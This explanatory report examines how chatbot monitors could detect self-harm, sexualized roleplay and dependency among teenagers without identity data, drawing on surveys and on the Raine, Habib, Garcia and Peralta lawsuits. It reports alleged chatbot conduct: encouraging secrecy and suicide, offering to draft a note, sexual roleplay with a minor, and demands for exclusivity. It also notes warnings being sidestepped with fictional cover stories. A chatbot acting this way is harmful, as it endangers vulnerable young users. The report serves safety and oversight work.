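# Detecting harm to teenagers in chatbot conversations without identity data

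## What harms are at issue, and what is a conversation signal?

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language. Companion chatbots are designed to act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. A widely used example is Character.AI, an app on which users talk with invented or borrowed characters. General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini do many tasks, from explaining algebra to drafting letters, but some users also confide in them. Teenagers use both kinds, and several families have sued, claiming that the conversations contributed to a child's death or injury. The Garcia case concerns a 14-year-old who had become attached to a character on Character.AI. In the Raine case, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection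 agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions.

Chatbot companies hold the conversations but often have no trustworthy record of a user's age, and asking everyone for an identity document or a face scan would require all users to give up some privacy. A monitor, meaning any program or human reviewer that examines conversations for signs of harm, may therefore have to rely on the conversations alone, without identity data (a name, contact details, an identity document, a face scan or a recorded date of birth).

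### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

The newest figures come from a July and August 2026 survey of 1,003 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, reported in the Family Online Safety Institute's *Parents and teens agree on how much teens use AI chatbots* (2026). Of these, 51% use a chatbot daily and 9% "almost constantly". Most look up facts (71%) or try to understand schoolwork (66%). 46% say that using a chatbot feels like talking to a human, as do 58% of daily users. The survey covered only teenagers who already use chatbots, so its percentages do not describe teenagers in general. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers that wider group and reports that 77% of US teenagers have used a chatbot or companion in their free time, and 47% do so at least weekly.

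Younger children use chatbots too. Thorn (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, surveyed more than 1,000 minors aged 9 to 17 during 2025 and found that 67% had used a chatbot or companion. It also found that 29% had turned to one for guidance or information on sensitive or personal matters.

An earlier report on AI companions, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), written for the family media nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that 72% of teenagers had used one at least once, 52% a few times a month or more, and 13% daily. Its broad definition included ChatGPT and similar tools when teenagers used them as companions. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with general chatbots, which would inflate the result. The 72% from 2025 and the 77% from 2026 measure different things, so the difference between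 them is little evidence of growth.

Surveys disagree about how many teenagers bring their feelings to a chatbot. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers in autumn 2025, found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. A survey by the Jed Foundation, a youth mental health nonprofit, found that 58% used chatbots for schoolwork and a similar share turned to them when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, according to *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026). The samples differ (Jed's 5,560 students came from 21 schools), but the difference in wording probably matters more. Kayla Anderson, who wrote the Jed report, said in *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (Langreo, 2026) that most young people use AI during difficult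 emotions but very few say they use it to get help. This suggests that a monitor that flags only requests for help will miss most of the conversations in which a teenager is upset.

Detection also has to cover products that aren't sold as companions. Pew found that 59% of teenagers had used ChatGPT, compared with 9% for Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) has a separate section on general chatbots used as companions.

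### The three harms

Self-harm covers deliberate self-injury, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. A user can disclose it in a conversation, or the chatbot's replies can make it worse. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) summarises Hinduja and Patchin's survey of 3,466 US teenagers, in which 13% to 15% of those who used conversational AI said they had seen messages promoting self-harm or suicide. The survey relies on teenagers' recollections, so it cannot show what the chatbot wrote or what came before it.

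Sexualized roleplay is an interactive story in which the chatbot plays a character in a romantic or sexual exchange with the user. Robb and Mann's survey found that 12% of teenagers used companions for role-playing or imaginative scenarios and 8% for romantic or flirtatious interactions, but neither figure shows how many of those exchanges became sexual. Aura, which sells online safety products, collected data from the devices of 3,000 teenagers. In OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025), the company's chief medical officer described conversations involving sex and violence.

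Dependency means use that a teenager cannot easily reduce and that displaces sleep, school or relationships. Both conditions are required, so a teenager who spends hours on a chatbot during a school project and then stops without trouble is not dependent. Surveys tend to measure only one of the two. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 20% of AI users aged 9 to 17, and 42% of daily users, said that a month without AI would be hard. That question covered homework tools as well as chatbots. On displacement, Robb and Mann found that 6% of teenagers who had used AI companions spent more time with them than with friends.

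Adults may never hear about these harms. Among chatbot users aged 9 to 17 in the Common Sense Media survey, 17% said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of them had told a trusted adult about the most recent time. For many of those who didn't, the conversation may be the only record.

The harms can also occur together in one account. In an invented example, a fifteen-year-old starts a fantasy story with a companion chatbot, and over some weeks the story turns romantic. She begins writing to the character past midnight and drops out of a sports team. By then the character is who she talks to, so after a bad argument at home she tells it that she wishes she were dead. A monitor that looked only for self-harm would find just that one late message, although the roleplay and signs of lost sleep had been visible for weeks.

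Survey evidence is consistent with this picture but doesn't prove it. The Jed report found more loneliness, more symptoms of anxiety and depression, and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts among students who used AI for companionship or when struggling emotionally. Anderson cautioned, in KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), that distressed students may simply be more likely to turn to AI. The psychologist Anne Maheux suspects that the effect runs both ways, since middle schoolers in her unpublished study who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier over time. The direction of causation matters less for detection than for assigning blame. If the harms tend to occur together, a monitor that finds evidence of one should check more closely for the others.

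### Where a signal can lie

A conversation signal is anything in the messages, or in their timing or number, that raises or lowers the estimated probability of harm. A question about suicide raises the estimate. A later remark that the user is writing an essay for health class lowers it, though perhaps not to its original level, since a teenager may use the essay as a cover story.

Some signals appear in a single message. A user who writes "nobody would notice if I was gone" may be complaining about a group chat or disclosing suicidal thoughts, but the message alone is reason enough to look more closely.

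Others appear only across a whole conversation. Suppose a user asks for help with a short story about a girl who hates her life. Over forty messages the user gives the girl a younger brother, a maths teacher and a scar, and near the end slips from "she" to "I". Each message would pass as fiction, so a program that scored them one at a time could easily find nothing.

Detecting change across conversations requires comparing them over a longer period. A user who asked about chemistry and joked about a band in September might, by November, start every conversation by saying how bad the day was and no longer mention any friends. Neither month's conversations would look alarming on their own.

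Patterns of use can be detected without reading any messages. If an account that used to be active for half an hour after school now sends messages from one to four in the morning on school nights, that change is some evidence of lost sleep. Daily use by itself is a poor signal, because half of teenage users report it. Duration is more informative. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that young people who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour on it, so several five-hour nights in a row would be well outside the usual range.

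In all four places, a signal can come from either the user or the chatbot. Most of the examples so far are user-side signals, which appear in what the user writes. Bot-side signals appear in what the chatbot writes, such as when it claims to be the only one who understands the user, asks for secrecy, or continues a romantic scene after the user has mentioned being in ninth grade. In the Hinduja and Patchin survey, 32.3% of users said a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and 23.1% said they had felt manipulated or pressured. This behavior would appear in the chatbot's messages.

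A message that encourages self-harm is wrong whoever receives it, so bot-side signals have the practical advantage that a monitor can record a fault without determining the user's age or whether the user was joking. Helpful replies can be informative too. In the Common Sense Media survey, 39% of the young people who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. When a chatbot offers a helpline, its software has in effect already classified the conversation as serious. Bot-side signals can miss danger, though, because if the chatbot changes the subject when a user is at risk, its messages may look harmless when read on their own.

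### Classifiers, flags and errors

No company can have people read every conversation, so large-scale monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores how strongly a text or image matches a category such as self-harm. The company chooses a threshold, and the system creates a record, called a flag, when a score passes it. The company decides separately what happens after a flag, such as a human review, a helpline message, or a notice to a parent.

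Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, cite a 2025 test of moderation systems on young people's conversations with AI. Even the best system missed roughly one in three risky interactions, a recall of about two-thirds. Lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall but reduces specificity, because the classifier also flags more song lyrics, history homework and dark jokes.

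Reviewers and parents will care most about precision, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all examined cases that are true cases. If a classifier works equally well on messages to a crisis line and messages to a homework helper, most of its crisis line flags will probably be right, but most of its homework flags may be wrong because harmless messages far outnumber true cases there.

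Base rates also depend on whether one counts teenagers, as surveys do, or messages, as a classifier may. A girl who confided in a chatbot on two evenings last year is included in Pew's 12%, even if those conversations were a tiny part of everything she typed. The share of messages that show distress is therefore likely to be far below the share of teenagers who have ever shown it.

Recall is also harder to check than precision. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading the flagged conversations and counting the mistakes, but to estimate recall they must search the unflagged conversations for cases the classifier missed.

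### Three levels of access

How much a monitor can detect depends on what data it may access. At level 1, it has only one conversation. It can detect signals in a single message or across the whole conversation, including the chatbot's side, but it cannot determine whether a conversation at two in the morning is a habit or an exception. Sometimes no other data is available because, as Common Sense Media points out, people can use ChatGPT without signing up.

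Level 2 adds pseudonymous history, which is past conversations linked to one account by a random code, with no identity data attached. This history can show change over time and patterns of use, but it may not correspond to one person. Of the young AI users in the Common Sense Media survey, 26% used a shared family device and 44% a school computer or tablet, so one account may mix two siblings' conversations, and one teenager's conversations may be spread over several accounts. The history may also reveal who the user is, because replacing the account name with a code doesn't remove a name typed into the chat. In Robb and Mann's survey, 24% of companion users had shared personal or private information such as a real name, a location or secrets.

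Level 3 adds an estimated age to the history. Age prediction uses an account's conversations and usage to estimate whether it belongs to someone under 18. This matters for sexualized roleplay, where the same words may be acceptable on a service for adults but harmful when the user is fourteen. Stated ages are a weak substitute. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. In Thorn's survey, 47% of minors had used an app, website or platform before reaching its minimum age.

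This level is disputed because an inferred age is itself a demographic attribute. The user never supplied it, the system must examine adults' conversations as well as teenagers' to infer it, and the company could use it for other purposes, such as advertising. The inference will also be wrong for some people, so adults who write like teenagers may lose features and teenagers who write like adults may get no protection. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 40% of parents and 27% of teenagers named unclear handling of teenagers' information as a drawback of chatbots, though large majorities of both would welcome warnings to parents.

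Defenders of age prediction can fairly answer the charge that it identifies people by pointing out that "probably under 18" is a coarse label, far less revealing than a passport or a face scan. The label is still demographic data, though, so a company working at level 3 should not claim that its monitor uses none. The need for an age also varies with the harm. Encouragement of self-harm is dangerous at any age, and so is a dependency that makes someone lose sleep, so a company can monitor for both at levels 1 and 2 and consider age only when deciding how to respond. The case for estimating age to detect harm therefore rests mainly on sexualized roleplay.

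## What warning signs appear in the lawsuits against OpenAI?

Two lawsuits against OpenAI each describe a teenager's conversations in enough detail to test how much a monitor without identity data could have noticed. In one, a 16-year-old used ChatGPT for hours a day and mentioned suicide more than two hundred times. In the other, a 15-year-old used it occasionally, talked about philosophy, and asked about suicide directly on one night. Both boys died. The families' allegations remain unproven.

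### The Raine complaint

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died. According to *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, he used ChatGPT for homework from September 2024, asking about geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and later asked about California's driving rules. In late autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and emotionally numb, and that life seemed meaningless. That December, according to the original *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), he wrote that it was calming to know suicide was possible, but that he never acted on intrusive thoughts. By January he and ChatGPT were discussing methods. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from a suicide attempt, and on 4 April he uploaded photographs of new self-inflicted injuries. On 11 April he uploaded a photograph of his preparations, hours before his mother found him dead.

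The parents' allegations also include warning signs in ChatGPT's own messages. It allegedly told their son that his brother knew only the side of him that he chose to show, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything. When he wrote that he wanted someone in the house to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the sign hidden.

The family's lawyers also quantified this history. The table below lists the main figures from the amended complaint and the level of access a monitor would need to obtain each.

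| Signal | What the family alleges | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90% | Level 1 for each message, level 2 for the total |
| Flagged messages per week | 2 or 3 in December 2024, over 20 by April 2025 | Level 2 |
| Mentions of suicide | 213 by the user, 1,275 by ChatGPT | Level 2 for the totals |
| Time spent | An average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, often past 2 a.m. | Level 2 |
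| Subject matter | Mental health themes in 67% of conversations | Level 2 |
| Age and reliance | Stored notes that he was 16 and called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline" | Level 2 |
| Final photograph | A self-harm score of 0% | Level 1 |

The software rated the likelihood of self-harm content at 50% or lower in 196 of the 377 flagged messages. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as the boy did, but not all of these mentions were encouragement. Chatbot replies are often longer than the messages they answer, and a reply that names a suicide helpline would presumably count as a mention.

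The flagged messages were also a small share of the conversation. The parents allege that the exchange eventually exceeded 650 messages a day. At that pace, 20 flagged messages in a week would be fewer than one in 200. The complaint also cites OpenAI's claim that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret because, if one message in 200 concerned self-harm, a program that never flagged anything would still be right 99.5% of the time.

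ChatGPT's memory, a feature that stores details from earlier conversations for use in later ones, included the boy's age. A monitor with access to that memory could have read that he was 16 without predicting his age or asking for ID. Users can lie about their age, but a teenager who mentions it while talking about school has little reason to lie.

### Were the scores logged at the time?

The complaint is unclear about when these scores were produced, and what OpenAI could have known depends on that timing. OpenAI's software may have scored each message as it arrived and stored the result. The lawyers write that its monitoring systems documented the boy's decline "in real-time", and they present the figures as those systems' records.

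The other possibility is that the lawyers took the chats from the boy's devices after his death and ran them through the Moderation API, a tool with which outside developers can score text and images for harmful content. Several details point this way:

- The parents say that they discovered the conversations only by searching his devices.
- The lawyers attribute the final photograph's score to the Moderation API by name.
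- They write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs, which suggests that they don't know whether OpenAI ever ran one.
- The original complaint already claimed that OpenAI's systems had tracked his decline, although the family filed it before they could use the lawsuit to demand internal records.

Counting mentions of suicide requires only the chats, and their timestamps would be enough to estimate hours of use. The second explanation therefore seems more likely for at least some of the scores, but only OpenAI's logs could show which is correct.

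If OpenAI logged the scores at the time, it had hundreds of self-harm flags on one account while the boy was alive, and would have to explain why nobody acted on them. If the lawyers generated the scores later, they show what OpenAI could have found with its own tool, but not what anyone there knew. Those scores might also differ from the ones the software would have given in early 2025, since companies update their classifiers.

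In another group of lawsuits, families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had internally flagged the attacker's account for gun violence (Michigan Public, 2026). That allegation concerns a different harm, so it is only weak evidence about self-harm scores in the Raine case.

### Three rules for raising an alarm

Whoever produced the scores, they can be used to work out how a monitor would have responded if it had calculated them as the messages arrived. Its response would have differed under each of three simple rules.

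**Acting on any message above 90%** needs only level 1 access, because the rule examines each message separately. It would have raised 23 alarms. The complaint doesn't date them, so the first could have come in December, with four months left to act, or in the final days.

The rule would also have missed the final photograph. The image classifier scored it 0%, possibly because it showed an object rather than an injury and its meaning therefore depended on the earlier conversations. ChatGPT's reply allegedly acknowledged what the picture was for, so a monitor that also checked the chatbot's replies could have found a signal in the same exchange.

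**A system could raise an alarm when weekly flags pass a limit.** Counting flags over a week requires level 2 access. A limit of five would not have raised an alarm in December, when there were two or three flags a week. A limit of 20 would have raised one by April at the latest. The complaint gives no weekly counts for the months between, when an alarm would have mattered most.

The total of 377 flags narrows the range somewhat. If the account produced three flags a week from September to the end of December, about 52 in all, the remaining 325 would fall in the 14 and a half weeks before his death, an average of more than 22 a week. Either the weekly number passed 20 well before April, or it rose far above 20 at the end. A limit of ten a week would almost certainly have raised an alarm before April, but we can't tell from the published figures whether it would have come in January or in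 March. Weekly totals would settle this without revealing the conversations.

Flags may also have risen partly because he was chatting more. The parents allege that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, a roughly tenfold increase, and flagged messages had grown by a similar factor since December. The share of his messages that mentioned self-harm may therefore have changed little. A monitor that tracked only this share could have missed the escalation that a count of flags would have caught. The count seems the better guide for a person at risk, because writing about self-harm twenty times a week is worrying however much else the person writes.

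**A system could act when intent, planning and a past attempt appear in one history.** This also requires level 2 access and software that can interpret text and images together. The parents' description of events, unlike the published counts, helps date this alarm. The questions about methods began by January, and the evidence of an attempt came in March. If he had also expressed intent by then, the alarm would have come at least 11 days before his death. His intent was explicit by 6 April, when he was discussing how his parents would feel and ChatGPT allegedly offered to draft a suicide note.

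The combination is probably the most convincing evidence of danger, but it appears late. A rule that requires a past attempt cannot help prevent the first one. Without that requirement, suicidal thoughts together with questions about methods might have raised an alarm in January, but the rule would also flag more crime writers and psychology students.

The figures from the lawsuit are evidence about recall in a single known case, but they can't be used to estimate precision, or how many people each rule would flag by mistake. All 377 flags come from one account, and the family's lawyers had no reason to collect messages from people who quoted a sad song or wrote a health essay and were fine.

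### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing of 25 November 2025, it called the teenager's death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's argument that his own "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI also argued that he got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was building a character.

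These arguments concern who is to blame, but some of them help the family's case on detection. If ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times, its software evidently recognised the subject each time. That is at least one referral for every four of the 377 flagged messages, though nobody has published how far the referrals and flags overlap. A monitor with level 2 access could have counted the referrals. One might follow a passing remark, but dozens on the same account would be good reason for a person to review it.

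Repeated helpline referrals suggest that the chatbot detected the topic and that its response was inadequate. They don't prove that anyone at OpenAI understood the boy's situation, because software generates the replies. A chatbot may also add a helpline number whenever certain words appear, without estimating how much danger the user is in.

According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI's evidence of earlier risk factors is what he told ChatGPT. If so, his history of suicidal thoughts was in the conversations, where a monitor could have found it. That history may weaken the claim that ChatGPT caused his death, but it strengthens the case for raising an alarm. The cover story would also have been less convincing if a monitor had checked it against all his conversations. A request for help with a fictional character looks harmless on its own, but much less so on an account that has uploaded photographs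 of injuries.

The parents allege in the amended complaint that ChatGPT continued the conversation despite making so many referrals because OpenAI had changed its instructions in May 2024. They say OpenAI replaced a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse such conversations with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". They add that the company's software was capable of stopping an exchange, since it refused requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats.

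The case is still pending and is now part of a San Francisco proceeding that coordinates similar lawsuits. A motion reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, including two that involve minors, Adam Raine and a 17-year-old named Lacey. The court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, and by June lawyers for another family counted 18, according to Hamit's *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT counts as a product is unresolved. OpenAI has called it a "software based service", and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) argues that this could decide the product liability claims if the court agrees. The families were still pursuing the litigation on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take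 Their Fight* appeared.

### The Habib complaint

On 14 October 2026, Charbel Habib and Soha Samaha, a Lebanese couple, sued OpenAI over the death of their son Mathias. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits the same day (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The family's lawyers expect the case to join the San Francisco proceeding.

Mathias Habib used ChatGPT very differently from Adam Raine. For nearly three years he asked it now and then about homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, his parents allege, the chatbot led him from Stoicism to Nietzsche, existentialism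 and nihilism, the view that life has no meaning. At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later, on 22 April. His parents say nobody alerted them.

Khaberni's *عائلة لبنانية تقاضي OPEN AI*, an Arabic report that draws on the complaint, includes more of the chatbot's replies. ChatGPT allegedly described suicide in approving terms, and answered the question of 30 March with another approving remark six minutes later. The family also alleges that OpenAI had recorded his age. OpenAI said in June, in response to the Canadian lawsuit, that it trains its models to direct users to real-world support when they express an intention to harm themselves.

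A usage limit would almost certainly have missed Mathias Habib, whose parents describe no excessive use and no long sessions at night. One conversation at two in the morning is an exception, and a limit strict enough to catch it would flag many teenagers who can't sleep. Adam Raine, by contrast, averaged 3.7 hours a day, more than three times the hour or so that surveys find young people spend on AI on days when they use it, so a two-hour limit would have flagged him by March.

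It is somewhat unclear how much he used the chatbot in the final months. In a statement published by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, his father refers to "a few conversations" over three months, while one of the lawyers describes months of philosophical conversations. LBCI, reporting on the police investigation, mentions prolonged exposure. These descriptions could all be true if he returned to the subject every week or two, but the number of messages would show how much evidence a monitor had to work with.

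The rules that work on the Raine figures are much less effective in this case. A weekly limit on flags would probably not have been reached, because discussions of Stoicism and Nietzsche rarely mention self-harm and a single direct question adds only one or two flags. The rule that requires intent, planning and a past attempt would also have failed, since the family describes no earlier attempt. Only the rule that acts on a single message had a realistic chance of raising an alarm. A first-person question about ending one's life is about as clear as a user-side signal can be, though nobody has published a score for it. An alarm at that point would have left 23 days to act.

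A monitor might have noticed the change of subject earlier, but such a change is a poor signal on its own. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. No list of dangerous words would include either. Many teenagers read Nietzsche or Camus, often for school, and an alarm for every conversation about the meaning of life would nearly always be wrong.

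The gradual change in topic is more useful as context for interpreting other signals. A philosophy student might ask whether suicide can ever be rational, and a monitor with access to only that conversation could reasonably classify the question as coursework. A similar question should be taken more seriously if the same account's conversations have moved from hiking routes to the pointlessness of life over three months. Making that distinction requires level 2 access, but only to interpret a signal that can be detected at level 1.

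A classifier that checked each of ChatGPT's replies on its own could have caught one that presented suicide favourably. The published accounts don't give the date of the first such reply, but if it came before 30 March, the classifier would have flagged the conversation before the boy had written anything alarming himself.

Mathias Habib's family alleges that on the night he died, ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear afterwards. People schedule posts every day, so a program that examined only that request would have had no reason to flag it. Similarly, the moderation tool gave Adam Raine's final photograph a score of 0%. In both cases, the last request was dangerous because of what the user had written in earlier conversations. A monitor limited to the current message could have caught Habib's question in March, but recognising the danger in his request on the final night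 would have required connecting it to that question.

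## What warning signs appear in the lawsuits against Character.AI?

Character.AI users often write as a character in a story that the chatbot helps to tell, so a message about love, death or going home may belong to the plot, the user's own life, or both. Adam Raine and Mathias Habib, by contrast, wrote to ChatGPT as themselves. Families in four states sued Character.AI between October 2024 and September 2025. Their accounts include warning signs that the OpenAI cases lack, such as sexual scenes with a child and chatbots that turned a teenager against his parents. The companies settled before any trial, so the allegations remain untested.

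### The Garcia complaint

Megan Garcia filed the first of the lawsuits after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) dates his first use of Character.AI to 14 April 2023, two weeks after he turned 14, and his death to 28 February 2024. He talked mostly with characters named after people in the television series *Game of Thrones*, and wrote that he had fallen in love with one of them, Daenerys, or "Dany". He used several personas, identities that users adopt for a story.

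The conversations became romantic and sexual. Both the user and the bot wrote these scenes, so the warning signs were in both sides' messages. A monitor could have recognized the romantic or sexual content from any one scene, but not necessarily that the user was 14. Garcia alleges that her son mentioned his age in his chats. If he did so in the same conversation as a sexual scene, level 1 access would have been enough to connect the two. If he told one character his age and had the romance with another, a monitor would have needed his chat history.

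The chatbot's own messages contained another warning sign. In one romantic scene, a character called the teenager "child" and "little lord". A monitor could treat the use of such names in a romantic scene as a fault in the chatbot without knowing anything about the user. Some flags would be mistaken, because a queen in a fantasy story may call a grown knight "child", but a company would lose very little by keeping that word out of love scenes.

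Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, gave a Senate subcommittee a copy of a May 2025 court order that quotes another exchange. Her son wrote that he was meaningless in a cruel world, but that he would keep living and trying to get back to Dany. The character then asked him to stay loyal and to ignore the romantic interest of other women. A monitor could have detected both the user's hopelessness and the chatbot's demand for exclusivity in these few lines at level 1.

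A monitor could not have relied on the description that a character's creator wrote for it. In a two-hour test for the lawsuit, a tester created a character with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone or be sexual. After a few exchanges, the character kissed the tester. A monitor would therefore need to check the chatbot's replies, but saved chats may not show the originals because Character.AI lets users rewrite them. Some replies in Setzer's saved chats are labelled "edited", and Garcia says she cannot tell whether the originals were more or less harmful. A program that analysed saved chats might attribute the user's words to the chatbot, a problem it would avoid by scoring each reply as the software produced it.

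### The statements about suicide

Setzer also told the Daenerys character that he was thinking of suicide. This signal was in his own messages, and one conversation would have shown it. When the character asked whether he had a plan, he said he was considering something but didn't know if it would work. The character allegedly replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it."

A crisis counsellor might also have asked about a plan, so the question itself wasn't wrong. It shows that the software had detected the subject, as ChatGPT's helpline referrals did in the Raine case. The failure was in the chatbot's next reply. A classifier that checked each reply on its own might have missed it, because it doesn't mention suicide or death. The classifier would have had to read the reply together with the question and answer before it.

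Elsewhere the character told the teenager "don't even consider that!", according to ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*. Because the same character both discouraged suicide and seemed to encourage it, a monitor that averaged its scores across a conversation could have rated the chatbot's behaviour acceptable. Scoring a conversation by its worst reply would give more false alarms but would be much safer here, since a good reply doesn't make a dangerous one harmless.

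Garcia also alleges that after her son had expressed suicidal thoughts, the character brought the subject up "over and over". No single message would show this pattern, but a program could detect it across a conversation by recording whether the user or the chatbot raises suicide each time. This would be more informative than the Raine lawyers' count of mentions, though a chatbot checking on a user's safety would also raise the subject.

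### The last exchange

On 28 February 2024, shortly before his death, Setzer promised to come home to the character, which asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it replied, "please do my sweet king".

Nothing in these lines refers to death. A classifier that examined them alone would probably have given them a low self-harm score, and rightly so, because characters in stories often come home. Their meaning depended on what he had written before, including his promise to keep living while he tried to get back to her. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by lawyers for the family, adds that the chatbot kept steering the conversation back to suicide and to "shifting" dimensions, or moving from this world into another. Someone who had read those messages could have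 understood "home" as a place he thought he could reach by dying.

Strictly, that reading requires level 2 access. But on a companion app, a single conversation can cover nearly as much as a user's full history, because a user may keep one chat with one character going for months. If Setzer did so, a monitor with level 1 access could have found the earlier messages, provided it read the whole chat and not only the latest screen.

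A better rule than adding "come home" to a list of dangerous phrases, which would be useless, would be to flag an account once its user discloses suicidal thoughts. From then on, the monitor would treat talk of leaving, going home or being together at last as possible references to suicide. This would still produce false alarms, but only among accounts that had already given some cause for concern. It is harder to decide how long the flag should last. Garcia's description of the suicide messages gives no dates, so it doesn't show whether the flag would have had to last for days or for months.

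The published exchange may also be incomplete. In a September 2025 court filing, the family's lawyers described another message that Setzer sent to the character minutes before his death, and called it the most significant evidence so far that the chats had caused his death. The public version of the filing blacks out the message. Garcia told the senators that she had not been allowed to read her son's final words because the company claimed them as trade secrets. If that message mentioned suicide openly, a level 1 monitor could have detected the danger that night after all, although it would have had only minutes to act.

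### What his family saw

Much of the evidence that Setzer was in trouble came from outside the chats. His mother alleges that by May or June 2023 he had become withdrawn, was spending more time alone in his bedroom, and had quit the junior varsity basketball team. By August he was tired and had lost interest in his classes. The school cited him six times for lateness and once disciplined him for falling asleep in class. In November and December he had five sessions with a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and recommended less time on social media.

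Sewell Setzer's parents took away his phone after he talked back to a teacher on 23 February 2024. He wrote in his journal that he was hurting because he couldn't stop thinking about Dany, a Character.AI chatbot. In an earlier entry, he wrote that he couldn't go a single day without her. These entries are some of the clearest signs of dependency in any of the cases, but a conversation monitor could have detected them only if he wrote the same things in the chats.

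Some of what happened at home would have left traces in the company's data:

- A boy who regularly oversleeps may have been sending messages late at night, which timestamps would show.
- He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version from a card meant for school snacks. The company could see the subscription, but billing records usually contain identity data.
- He once used his mother's computer to open a new email account and, with it, a new Character.AI account.
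- When he lost his phone he tried to reach the app through her Kindle and then her work computer, so the company might have recorded attempts from unfamiliar devices.

The new account would have made detection harder, because it started with an empty history. A monitor might have seen one user become less active and another appear, with nothing to connect them. The five days without his phone could have appeared as a gap followed by intense use, but a family holiday could produce the same pattern.

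Hours of use would not have helped much either. Character.AI users spend more than two hours a day on the app on average, according to public reporting that Garcia cited in her testimony, so the two-hour limit that would have flagged Adam Raine would also flag an ordinary user. A companion app would have to compare users with their own earlier habits, or look at when they write instead of how long.

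His parents and therapist saw his decline but not the conversations that might have explained it, and the people who could see the conversations did not know about the decline.

### Juliana Peralta

In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, sued Character.AI over her death. She had downloaded the app in August 2023, when Apple's App Store rated it for ages 12 and up, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. She died that November. Reporters from CBS News's *60 Minutes* read more than 300 pages of her conversations with Hero, a chatbot based on a video game character. The early chats were about arguments with friends and difficult classes. Later she told Hero she felt suicidal, and the reporters counted 55 such statements.

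A monitor would not have needed all 55. A statement like this is a user-side signal that a classifier can detect at level 1. Peralta allegedly also told the chatbot several times that she planned to take her own life. The repetition would have given a monitor many chances to catch what it had missed the first time. Even a classifier that recognised only half of such messages would almost certainly have caught several if her wording varied, though it might have missed them all if she used the same phrase each time.

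The total can also be roughly compared with the weekly limits that the Raine figures suggested. If she used the app from the start of August to the end of November, 55 statements would average just over three a week. The rate was probably higher in her last weeks, since the early conversations were about other things. A limit of five flags a week might well have raised an alarm, but a limit of 20 probably would not have. A limit based on one heavy ChatGPT user could therefore miss a child who wrote less but was in at least as much danger.

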